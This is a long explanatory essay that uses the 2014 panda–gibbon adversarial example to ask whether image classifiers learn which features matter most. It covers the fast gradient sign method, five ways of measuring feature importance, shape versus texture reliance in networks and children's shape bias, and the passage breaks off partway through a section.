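# Whether neural networks learn which features matter most: shape, texture and the panda–gibbon case

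## The panda, the gibbon and the argument about ranked features

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "giant panda" or "gibbon". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network labels most of a large collection of photographs correctly. The network ends up using whatever properties of the photographs helped with this, rather than rules written by a programmer, such as that pandas have round ears.

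Some of those properties ought to matter more than others. A panda and a gibbon have very different bodies, but a small patch of black fur could belong to either, so a sensible ranking would put body shape near the top and surface detail well below it. In 2014 three researchers at Google published a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks learn such a ranking. They altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for anyone to notice, and a leading network labelled it "gibbon" with near certainty.

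### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. Each pixel of an 8-bit greyscale image holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The network in the panda demonstration was GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each image category.

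The network has 22 layers between its input and output, with about 6.8 million weights in total. Most of the layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the whole image. At each step, a filter multiplies the numbers in a small window, say 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, by its weights and adds up the results. A filter in the first layer covers only a few pixels, enough to detect an edge or a spot of colour. Because each layer works on the output of the one before, a unit deep in the network can respond to a large part of the animal. The last step, called softmax, turns the 1,000 final scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Researchers usually call these numbers probabilities or confidences, but they don't measure how often the network is right, and a network can give a very high confidence to a wrong answer.

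Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For one labelled photograph, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times with different batches of photographs.

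GoogLeNet's photographs came from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled images. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built the version for an annual competition. They gathered pictures from Flickr and other search engines, paid online workers to check what each one showed, and used 1,000 categories, none of which contains another. The categories include giant panda, gibbon and nematode, a kind of worm that comes up again below. Competitors had about 1.2 million images to train on, and the organisers withheld the labels of 100,000 more for the test.

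GoogLeNet won the 2014 competition with an error rate of 6.67%. An answer counted as wrong only if the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses, and the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each picture. A single network with a single crop had an error rate of 10.07%. Russakovsky and colleagues had a person practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 from the test set. That person got 5.1% wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet. A second person, with less practice and a smaller sample, got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet was good at telling similar animals apart. Confusions between closely related categories, such as breeds of dog or species of monkey, made up 37% of the first person's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's.

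Later networks did even better, and Birchfield notes that the winning error was down to 2.25% by 2017. But GoogLeNet was already a good classifier, especially of animals, so poor training doesn't easily explain what follows.

### Features, shape and texture

Here, a feature is any property of the input that a network can compute and use, whether or not a person would notice it. The roundness of an ear is a feature, and so is a faint statistical regularity spread over ten thousand pixels, if the network can detect it.

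Shape is the spatial arrangement of an object's contours. Global shape is the whole outline, and local shape is the form of the parts, such as a paw or an ear. Texture is a repeated fine-grained surface pattern, such as fur. Russakovsky and colleagues had people grade all 1,000 categories by how much texture they have. In those grades, a punching bag has none, a horse a little, a sheep a medium amount and a honeycomb a lot. The border between shape and texture is partly a matter of scale, since every hair in a coat has its own outline. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggests thinking of texture as "shape at a fine scale".

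Pandas can also be recognized by their large black and white patches in a fixed arrangement, which are neither outline nor texture in this sense. The alteration in the demonstration left these patches intact too, which matters a little for the argument below.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed by a small amount so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label of their choosing, and for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. This contradicted the natural expectation they had started from, that tiny changes would not affect a good network's answer "because small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". In their best-known figure,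 an earlier ImageNet network, AlexNet, labels a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich".

The effect of these changes depends far more on their pattern than on their size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

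Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require an invisible change to the image, and some changes are easy to see. The change to the panda image is invisible, which is why they and others treat it as the standard case.

### The 2014 demonstration

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, explains the trick by comparing it to training. Training uses the gradient of the cost with respect to the weights to work out how to change the network so that it does better on a picture. The trick takes the gradient of the same cost with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the picture so that the network does worse on it.

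Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method. The change to add to the picture is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label, "panda". θ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed, and J is the cost. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each number in the picture, showing how fast the cost rises as that number rises. The sign function reduces each entry to its direction, +1 or −1. The small constant ε sets how far each number moves. The altered picture is x + η.

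The method ignores the sizes of the gradient entries and uses only their signs because the three researchers allowed no single number in the picture to change by more than ε. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change at that position. Since each position has its own limit, the sum is largest when every number changes by the full ε, upwards where the gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative. The method therefore changes almost every number in the picture by the same tiny amount.

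For the panda, ε was .007. The figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* has three pictures, with GoogLeNet's top label for each:

| Picture | Top label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | panda | 57.7% |
| The sign pattern by itself | nematode | 8.2% |
| Photograph plus .007 times the sign pattern | gibbon | 99.3% |

The network gave the wrong label a much higher probability than it had given the right one. Its original probability of 57.7% for "panda" corresponds to a loss of about 0.55. After the change, the 999 categories other than "gibbon" had a combined probability of only 0.7%, so the loss for the "panda" label was at least 4.96, at least nine times as high.

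The sign pattern in the middle row looks like coloured static, and Elsayed and colleagues point out that people find no meaningful structure in it even when it is magnified. GoogLeNet's top label for it was a worm, with confidence that was low but well above the 0.1% that an even spread over 1,000 categories would give. So there is no sign of a faint gibbon in the pattern. But a network's response to the pattern alone at full strength is weak evidence about what the pattern does when added to a panda photograph at a tiny fraction of that strength.

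GoogLeNet converts whole-number pixel values to decimals, and Goodfellow and colleagues give .007 as the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after that conversion. This would fit a converted scale from −1 to 1, where one step is 2/255, or about .0078. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later article for general readers, Goodfellow adds that the alteration exists only in the 32-bit decimal values fed to the network and does not change the 8-bit version used for publication. By his account, the two printed panda images are identical.

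The step pushes the picture away from "panda" without aiming at any other label, and this network happened to classify the result as "gibbon". The only label in the formula is y, the correct one, and the step only raises the loss for that label. In the 2013 ostrich examples, by contrast, the researchers had picked the wrong label in advance. Retellings often blur this difference, and even the caption in Goodfellow's article, which describes a picture modified "so that a machine learning model thinks it is a gibbon", can leave the impression that a gibbon was the goal. The difference matters here because it means the case was not a test of whether the network would favour gibbon fur painted onto a panda over the panda itself. The perturbation is fainter than any fur, and the step could exploit anything that lowered the score for "panda".

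The same one-step method worked across whole test sets, not just on one photograph. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of .25, Goodfellow and colleagues got one kind of network to mislabel 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ε of .1 produced an error rate of 87.15% at an average confidence of 96.6%. The researchers attributed the failures to many tiny changes adding up in a network that behaves almost linearly. The problem has persisted since GoogLeNet, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, still introduces it with a picture of a panda.

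### The argument in four premises

The expectation that the panda should have stayed a panda rests on an argument that few people spell out. It has four premises.

1. Shape is more diagnostic than fine surface detail. That is, taken alone, it is better at telling the categories apart.
2. Training gives more weight to more diagnostic features.
3. A feature with more weight prevails when lesser features disagree with it.
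4. The perturbation leaves the panda's shape intact.

The first two premises imply that a trained network gives shape more weight than surface detail. The third is that the label should follow shape when the two conflict, and the fourth is that the altered picture still has a panda's shape. The network should therefore still label the picture "panda", but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon". The argument is valid if its terms keep the same meaning throughout, so at least one premise is false or needs qualifying.

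Each has some merit. The first is close to common sense for this pair of animals, since one is barrel-shaped with short legs and the other is slender with very long arms. But GoogLeNet had to sort images into 1,000 categories, and Szegedy and colleagues show a Siberian husky beside an Eskimo dog to illustrate how alike two categories can be.

Training should make a network rely more on a feature if doing so lowers the loss, which is what the second premise seems to describe. But the premise uses "weight" to mean something like importance, which has to be defined before anyone can measure it. A weight in the network is one of 6.8 million numbers, and no single one represents "shape", which the network would have to assemble from many filters over many layers.

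The third premise sounds almost like a definition of "more weight". It also reduces the decision to a contest between one strong feature and one weak one, when a network may be combining thousands.

The fourth premise looks safest. No pixel value changed by more than about one step in 255, while the edge between a black ear and a pale background can easily span a hundred steps. People see the same panda, and Goodfellow takes this as proof that the correct answer can still be found in the image. One could question whether "gibbon" is strictly a mistake, since an altered image is no longer a photograph of any real scene. Elsayed and colleagues define the true category as the one people gave the unaltered image, and it is hard to object to this when nobody can see the change. The premise doesn't specify whether "intact" refers to the shape in the picture or to the shape as the network's layers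 register it.

The demonstration alone can't show where the fault lies, because a fault in any of the four places could produce the same wrong label. Surface detail might predict ImageNet's categories better than it seems to, or training might favour features for reasons other than how well they separate the categories. Many weak features might together outweigh a strong one. Or a change too small to blur the panda's outline in the image might still distort the network's representation of that outline a few layers in.

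## What it means for one feature to outrank another

The panda argument depends on some features being more important than others. Researchers measure a feature's importance in at least five ways, and these can rank the same features differently even in a very small model.

### Five measures and one small model

Take a classifier with two categories, panda and gibbon, and four features. S is the animal's shape, and T1, T2 and T3 are three texture features of its fur. Each feature is +1 if it fits a panda, −1 if it fits a gibbon, and 0 if it is missing from the picture. The model computes

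score = 2S + T1 + T2 + T3

and answers "panda" if the score is above zero and "gibbon" if it is below. Suppose that in ordinary photographs all four features match the animal, so every panda scores 5 and every gibbon −5.

Diagnosticity is how well a feature alone distinguishes the classes in a given dataset. It is a property of the data, so calculating it doesn't require a model. In these photographs, each of the four features separates the animals perfectly by itself, so all four are equally diagnostic.

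A feature's weight is the number the model multiplies it by. Shape has a weight of 2 and each texture feature has a weight of 1, so shape ranks first by weight.

Reliance is how much the model's performance falls when someone removes a feature. With S set to zero in every photograph, the pandas still score 3. With all the texture features set to zero instead, they still score 2. The gibbons' scores mirror these, so neither change alters any of the model's answers. By this measure the model relies on neither shape nor texture, although removing both would leave it with no features left to use.

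A model prefers one feature to another in conflict if that feature decides the answer when the two point to different classes. If a picture has a panda's shape and one gibbon-like texture feature, with the other two absent, the score is 2 − 1 = 1 and the answer is "panda". If all three texture features are gibbon-like, the score is 2 − 3 = −1 and the answer is "gibbon". So whether this model prefers shape to texture depends on how many texture features conflict with the shape.

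Decodability is how accurately a feature can be read from a network's internal activity, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers usually measure it with a probe, a small extra classifier trained on that activity. Suppose a model computes a feature B, for bamboo in the background, and then multiplies it by zero. A probe could read B perfectly even though B would never affect the model's answer.

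| Measure | Shape | One texture feature | All three texture features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosticity (accuracy from this alone) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight | 2 | 1 | 3 in total |
| Reliance (accuracy lost without it) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict with shape | n/a | shape wins, 2 to 1 | texture wins, 3 to 2 |
| Decodability | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros for reliance depend on the photographs as well as the model. Suppose that shape points to the right animal only 90% of the time and each texture feature 80% of the time, with independent errors. The full model is then right 94.4% of the time, compared with 89.6% without shape and 90% without texture. The weights haven't changed, but the model now relies on both shape and texture, about equally.

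### Where the measures come apart in real networks

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that much of the debate has confused how much a network relies on a feature with which feature it follows when shape and texture conflict. A network may follow texture in a conflict because texture is more conspicuous in that test image, even if it isn't the better predictor. It may also rely heavily on a cue in ordinary photographs and still not follow it in a conflict. Reliance is harder to measure in photographs than in a formula. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their image transformations weaken a feature without fully removing it, and can introduce artefacts.

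Being able to decode a feature from a network's activity is even weaker evidence that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, notes that this activity can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear case of this. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black rectangles, which it learned to do without errors. This kind of network divides a picture into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each. They then trained probes to read the total from individual patches at each layer. They also copied a patch's numbers from one picture's run into another's to see whether the answer changed.

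In the last layers, probes could read the total from a patch containing an object with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations for those patches did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse. Yet when Huang and Chang copied the middle-layer activations for one object in a two-object picture into a picture with only that object, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. They tested one network on very simple pictures, but the pattern held for 20 pairs of them.

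Correlated features cause a further problem for probes. Shape and texture always match in the panda photographs, so a probe trained to predict shape could do so perfectly from T1 alone, even if the network computed nothing about shape.

### Is importance just the size of a weight?

In *neural nets already determine the key features*, a two-sentence wiki page on the online forum LessWrong, Rivera (2017) says that networks already work out which features matter to a decision. Rivera says a feature's importance is "represented by the weight on a particular neuron/input-feature".

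Similar ideas persist in applied work. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a medical review, describes importance in linear models as "directly inferred from model coefficients" (the weights), but warns that some coefficients are too uncertain to take at face value.

Ranking features by weight is reasonable for a model that adds up its weighted inputs, as long as the inputs share a scale and vary independently, because a bigger weight then moves the score more. It fails quickly when those conditions don't hold.

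A feature's weight depends on the scale used to record it. If someone records shape as +10 or −10 instead of +1 or −1, a weight of only 0.2 produces the same scores. Shape then has the smallest weight of the four, but the model's answers don't change.

Statisticians avoid this by first putting all the inputs on a common scale, but the units between a network's input and output have no fixed scale. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) describes how, in a network built from ReLU units, multiplying everything coming into a unit by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network computing exactly the same function. This works because a ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. GoogLeNet is built from these units.

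Asiaee rescaled units by factors between 0.01 and 100, then applied a method that keeps the units whose activity varies most. The rescaled networks behaved identically, but the sets of units the method kept overlapped about as much as random choices would. A score that multiplied this variation by the squared size of the outgoing weights chose the same units every time. So a sensible measure can include weights, provided something else in it cancels out the arbitrary scale.

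Correlation between features causes a different failure. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal the model needs and d is an unrelated disturbance. For example, x₁ could be the measured darkness of an animal's fur, which depends partly on the lighting, and x₂ a measurement of the lighting alone. The model recovers the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂. The weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, even though the lighting is unrelated to which animal is in the picture.

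An input like x₂, which improves predictions without being predictive itself, is called a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests lighting and weather as possible suppressors in image classification. If x₂ measures lighting, the model uses it to correct for lighting and would do worse without it. The weight on x₂ therefore gives a fair idea of how much the model relies on it, but a very poor idea of how diagnostic it is.

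A feature's weight also depends on how many copies of it the model has. In the panda photographs T1, T2 and T3 always agree, so a model with a single texture feature of weight 3 would give the same answers, and texture would then have a larger weight than shape. If texture were instead divided into 300 identical features with a weight of 0.01 each, anyone reading the weights would conclude that texture hardly matters. As long as T1, T2 and T3 agree, the photographs don't determine how to divide the weight between them, because weights of 1, 1 and 1 produce the same scores as 3, 0 and 0, or 5, −1 and −1.

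All of this concerns a model whose inputs are already named features, but a deep network's inputs are pixels, and it has to build the features itself. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the units of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They argue that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a combination of units in a layer. Often the direction is a single unit, but some units respond to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another unit detected cars, and the next layer spread that feature over several units that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. A weight on one of those dog units applies to both cars and dogs, so it can't be the importance of either.

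They did find that weights can be very informative once one knows which features they connect. For example, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one are positive along the line of the curve, so one can see from them how the later detector works. But knowing how the network builds a feature doesn't establish how much that feature affects the final label.

### Redundant features and features that work together

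Measures that don't use the weights have difficulties too. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) compares several definitions of importance based on how much a variable helps an ideal predictor. Marginal importance is how much the variable helps alone, which is close to diagnosticity. Conditional importance is how much it adds when all the other variables are already known. Shapley importance is the average of what it adds over every order in which the variables could be introduced.

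In the panda photographs, each of the four features has full marginal importance, because any one of them is enough on its own. Each has zero conditional importance, because the other three are also enough. Shapley importance gives each a quarter of the credit. All three values are correct, but none matches the 2:1 ratio of the weights.

*xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring importance, points out that redundancy also makes reliance depend on how one removes a feature. A common alternative to blanking is shuffling, which gives each photograph the feature values of another photograph chosen at random. Suppose half the photographs show pandas and half show gibbons. Shuffling shape gives about half the photographs the wrong animal's shape, but the three texture features outweigh it and no answer changes. Shuffling the three texture features together gives about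 half the photographs the wrong animal's texture, and the model mislabels all of those. Accuracy drops to about 50%, whereas blanking the same features did not lower it.

Shuffling a feature makes it conflict with other features, so the test largely measures which feature the model prefers when they conflict, rather than how much it relies on each. The test also uses pictures unlike any the model normally handles. Training a new model without the feature avoids these problems but measures something different. A new model trained without shape would learn to use texture and make no errors. This would show that shape wasn't needed to classify the data, but not how the original model used it.

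Some features matter only in combination, so measuring them one at a time can miss them. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen consider an outcome that is the product of two independent variables, Z and W, plus noise. Each variable has an average of zero and is as likely to be positive as negative. Knowing Z alone does not help predict the outcome, because W could give the product either sign, and the same is true of knowing W alone. Both variables therefore have zero marginal importance, though together they determine the outcome except for the noise.

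We can add a third variable Q, an imperfect copy of Z whose correlation with Z is 0.9. The conditional importance of W is then 1, that of Z is 0.19, and that of Q is zero. Z and W enter the formula for the outcome in the same way, and Z scores lower only because Q can largely replace it.

Yudkowsky's *Neural Categories* (2008) describes imaginary objects in which the meaning of one feature depends on another. A sea-blue colour is strong evidence that an object contains vanadium, and so is a spheroid shape, but an object with both always contains palladium. No weighted sum of the two features can represent this, because if each raises the score for vanadium, both together raise it further. The model needs an extra unit that responds to the combination. An average importance for colour would hide that colour counts for vanadium in some objects and against it in others.

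### A strict order or a weighted sum

When features favour different answers, the model's choice depends on how it combines them, so a ranking alone doesn't determine the result. Psychologists who study how people choose between two options have named the main ways of combining cues, and *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) defines them. In Take The Best, a person checks cues from the most to the least reliable and stops at the first that favours one option. In Tallying, every cue counts equally. In Weighted Additive, the person multiplies each cue by its importance and adds up the results, as the panda model does.

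Suppose an image combines a panda's shape with three gibbon-like texture features. Take The Best, with shape as the top cue, gives "panda" because it stops before reaching texture. Tallying gives "gibbon" by three to one, and the panda model also gives "gibbon", by three to two. With only one opposing texture feature, both Take The Best and the panda model give "panda". A test that sets shape against a single weaker feature therefore can't show whether a model ranks features in a strict order or just gives shape a larger weight.

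A weighted sum can imitate a strict order if the weights are uneven enough. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) represents Take The Best with weights that double at each rank. Four features could have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so each is greater than all the lower ones combined. This becomes impractical with many features. With 1,000, the top weight would be 2⁹⁹⁹ times the bottom one, or about 5 followed by 300 zeros. The 32-bit numbers in which many networks store their weights only go up to about 3 followed by 38 zeros.

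The imitation also works only if each feature is fully present or fully absent. Suppose the animal is half hidden and its shape registers as +0.1 instead of +1. With a weight of 8, shape contributes only 0.8, so even the lowest-ranked texture feature, at −1, is enough to make the answer "gibbon". Under a true strict order, any trace of a panda's shape would make the answer "panda", whatever the texture.

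The panda argument's third premise is that the feature with more weight prevails when lesser features disagree with it. This is therefore true of a strict order. In a weighted sum, the feature with more weight prevails over any single lesser feature that is equally strong, but several lesser features together can outweigh it. GoogLeNet computes its 1,000 final scores as weighted sums of the activity in the previous layer. Its earlier layers could in principle learn to suppress texture signals whenever the shape is clear, which would amount to a strict order, but the design doesn't require this.

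### Two other kinds of hierarchy

People also call networks hierarchical because later layers combine simple features into more complex ones, which is different from ranking features by importance. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found detectors for edges and curves in early layers and for dog heads and cars in later ones. The network detects a car from windows above wheels, and a dog's head from parts such as eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

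A network's layers show the order in which it builds features, which can differ from how much it relies on them. Edges come first, but the network may rely on them more than on anything else, because without its edge detectors it would lose most of what it builds from them. A late layer doesn't necessarily favour shape either, since a dog-head detector is built partly from fur detectors. Olah and colleagues remark that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found shape information in deeper layers which the networks did not consistently use to classify.

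A tree of categories is another kind of hierarchy, in which a panda is a bear, a gibbon is an ape, and both are mammals. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for such trees inside four language models. Probes could recover which category belonged to which in all four, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they found often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. Such a tree arranges the labels, not the evidence for them, so a network could correctly represent that pandas are bears and gibbons are apes and still tell the two apart by their fur.

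## Whether shape is the more diagnostic feature

The first premise of the panda argument is that shape distinguishes the categories better than fine surface detail does. How well a feature distinguishes categories depends on which pictures and categories are used, and the premise specifies neither. It could be judged by any of three standards.

How diagnostic a feature is can be judged against three standards. The first is the training set, which for GoogLeNet was ImageNet. The second is the setting where the network will be used, such as a forest where an automatic camera photographs animals at night. The third is human practice, meaning what people go by when they call something a panda. A feature can meet one standard and fail another. If the same zoo fence appeared behind every panda in the training set and behind no other animal, it would be a perfect guide to pandas in that set but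 useless in the forest.

### The case for shape

Kenderla, Kim and Kibbe (2023) point out in *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features* that a rigid object's shape stays much the same when the light changes, while its surface can look quite different. At a distance, when an animal is 20 pixels tall instead of 200, its fur turns into flat colour, but its outline is often still recognizable. Mud, rain and moulting change an animal's coat but not its limbs. These are good reasons to prefer shape if conditions in the forest vary more than they did in the training set.

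But an animal's outline changes with its pose. A gibbon hanging by one arm and a gibbon sitting with its knees drawn up have very different outlines and the same fur. Shape is a reliable guide only if the network can recognize it across poses.

It also isn't obvious what counts as the same shape. Kenderla and colleagues showed children a named cut-out and asked which of three others had the same name. One had the same outline, and another matched only in whether it had a hole. The children sometimes chose the second instead of the first.

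### How children extend a new name

The best-known evidence about how people classify objects comes from experiments like one that the psychologists Landau, Smith and Jones ran in 1988. They showed children an unfamiliar object, gave it a nonsense name such as "dax", and asked which other objects were also daxes. According to a Macmillan textbook, the children most often chose the object with the same shape, even when its texture or size was different. Psychologists call this the shape bias.

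In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson, Smith and colleagues review 30 years of research on children's shape bias. They concede that the original sample and statistical tests fall short of today's standards, but argue that the effect has held up. A child's vocabulary predicts the bias better than age does, and when researchers taught young children to attend to shape early, the children learned nouns faster outside the laboratory.

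Some studies have failed to find the shape bias, and small changes to the task can weaken it. Children go by shape when they have to pick one object from several, but when an experimenter holds up one soft object at a time and asks "Is this a dax?", they accept matches in material as well as shape. Sixteen-month-olds who sat in a highchair, where they usually eat, relied on material more than those who sat at a table.

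To do the task, a child needs to know that shape, rather than colour or texture, probably determines the name. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the standard objects are very simple and that the right answer matches exactly, so the task doesn't test whether children can recognize complicated shapes. Kucker and colleagues describe the shape bias as a "first best guess" about a new category, which people refine as they learn more.

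The guess fits the words children learn early. Samuelson and Smith (1999), in *Early noun vocabularies*, asked 13 students whether the things named by each of 312 common early nouns are alike in shape, colour or material. A noun counted for a feature if at least 11 students agreed, and it could count for more than one. By this test, 48% of the nouns name things alike in shape, 16% things alike in material and 4% things alike in colour, while 39% had no clear answer. But a diagnostic feature must also differ between categories, and roundness, which all balls share, doesn't distinguish them from oranges.

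Animals are a partial exception, which matters for pandas and gibbons. Booth and Waxman (2002), in *Word learning is 'smart'*, showed 24 three-year-olds the same wooden objects with different stories. Half of the children heard that the object was a kind of animal, for instance one whose mother and father gave it hugs at bedtime. The other half heard that it was a tool, for instance one that an astronaut had made for her spaceship. The experimenter then asked whether altered copies had the same name:

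| Altered copy | Accepted after a tool story | Accepted after an animal story |
|---|---|---|
| Different size | 100% | 98% |
| Different texture | 92% | 65% |
| Different shape | 48% | 40% |

Shape mattered in both groups, but texture mattered much more to the children who thought of the object as an animal. With 12 children in each group, the difference for texture is only just statistically significant.

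How much children rely on shape also depends on their language. Yoshida and Smith (2001), in *Early noun lexicons in English and Japanese*, gave two-year-olds names for toy creatures with rounded bodies and eyes. English-speaking children extended the names by shape alone, but Japanese-speaking children extended them only when the new creature also matched in other ways, such as texture. Japanese uses different counting words for animals and objects, and the Japanese-speaking children's vocabularies were more evenly balanced between animal and object names.

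People may also treat shape as evidence of what a thing is, rather than as what makes it that thing. Booth and Waxman describe an experiment by Bloom, Markson and Diesendruck in which four-year-olds saw a nonsense object come out of a box that fitted it exactly. The children applied a new name to the object but not its box, although the two had the same shape.

So how people name things only partly supports the first premise. Shape is usually their best single guide to what a new name applies to, but when the name is for an animal, many people, even two- and three-year-olds, also want the surface to match.

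### What small patches contain

ImageNet's categories are often narrower than the nouns a toddler learns. Psychologists call everyday categories such as "dog" and "chair" basic-level categories, and Kenderla and colleagues note that their members tend to have similar shapes. The image collection ecoset has 1.5 million images in 565 basic-level categories, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025). ImageNet instead divides dogs into many breeds. A Chesapeake Bay retriever has much the same outline as other retrievers, so its wavy coat is a better clue to its breed than its shape.

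Burgert and colleagues found that a network relied unusually heavily on texture to recognize this breed, as it did for the stingray, the bath towel and the bolete, a kind of mushroom. In 88% of ImageNet's categories, the network relied more on local shape than on texture. But these figures measure how much the network relied on each feature, not how diagnostic the feature is, and networks trained on medical or satellite images rely on different features from those trained on photographs.

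A network's reliance on a feature is easy to confuse with how diagnostic that feature is. When researchers blur or distort a picture, the fall in accuracy depends both on how much the network used the damaged feature and on how much information about the category the damage removed. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, estimated the lost information without using a neural network. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, then calculated how far apart 16 categories lay compared with the spread within each category, before and after the damage. The result depends on the measurements they chose, so it is only a rough estimate of how much information a feature could give an ideal classifier.

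Another approach is to give a network only small pieces of the picture. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) modified ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, so that each unit in its last convolutional layer could respond only to a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The picture is 224 pixels wide, so even the largest patch covers only about 2% of it.

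For each patch, the modified network computes 2,048 features and combines them into a score for each of the 1,000 categories. It then averages the scores over all the patches and turns the averages into probabilities. Brendel and Bethge call this design a BagNet, because it treats the picture as a bag of patches in no particular order. It can't use the arrangement of parts across the picture, including an animal's whole outline. They remark that five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence for "bike" in such a design than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

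With 17-pixel patches, the BagNet had the correct label among its five best guesses for 80.5% of pictures, about the same as AlexNet, the network in the 2013 ostrich examples. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%. A single GoogLeNet, which can use the whole picture, scored 89.9% with a single crop.

Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could find the patches that contributed most to each answer. For flamingos, these patches showed the beak, which led to confusion with storks. For book jackets, they showed the text on the cover. For tench, a large fish, they often showed human fingers against a greenish background. Many of ImageNet's photographs of tench show an angler holding one up.

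The experiment shows that small patches are highly diagnostic in ImageNet, even without global shape. It doesn't show that texture is, because a 33-pixel patch can also contain local shape, such as an eye or a beak. Brendel and Bethge found much of the evidence around the contours of objects and, for animals, at the eyes and legs. The experiment also doesn't show that outlines are less diagnostic than patches, which would require testing a comparable network that sees only outlines.

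Ordinary networks may also use information that a BagNet can't. VGG-16, a 16-layer network, worked much like a BagNet. When Brendel and Bethge masked parts of a picture more than about 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16's score was nearly the sum of the separate effects, and in a BagNet it is exactly the sum. VGG-16 also got 79.4% right, down from 90.1%, on pictures scrambled into textures that people found hard to recognize. But in deeper and more accurate networks, the effect of masking one part depended more on the other parts. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results in line with earlier findings that networks do better on ordinary photographs when they use shape and texture together.

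### Whether a tail is special

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that no feature is wrong from the classifier's side if it predicts the label. The presence of "a tail" or "ears" is "no more natural to a classifier ...". A person looking at the tench result, by contrast, will probably feel that the BagNet has picked the wrong feature.

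Their argument starts from a definition. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that over the whole dataset the number has an average of zero and a variance of one. With two categories, the label y is +1 for one and −1 for the other. The usefulness of the feature is

ρ = E[y · f(x)]

where E means the average over the data. Suppose that half the pictures show pandas, and that a shape feature of +1 or −1 matches the label 90% of the time in each category. Its usefulness is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A texture feature that matches 80% of the time has a usefulness of 0.6. Usefulness is therefore close to diagnosticity in the sense used here, and it too changes with the photographs.

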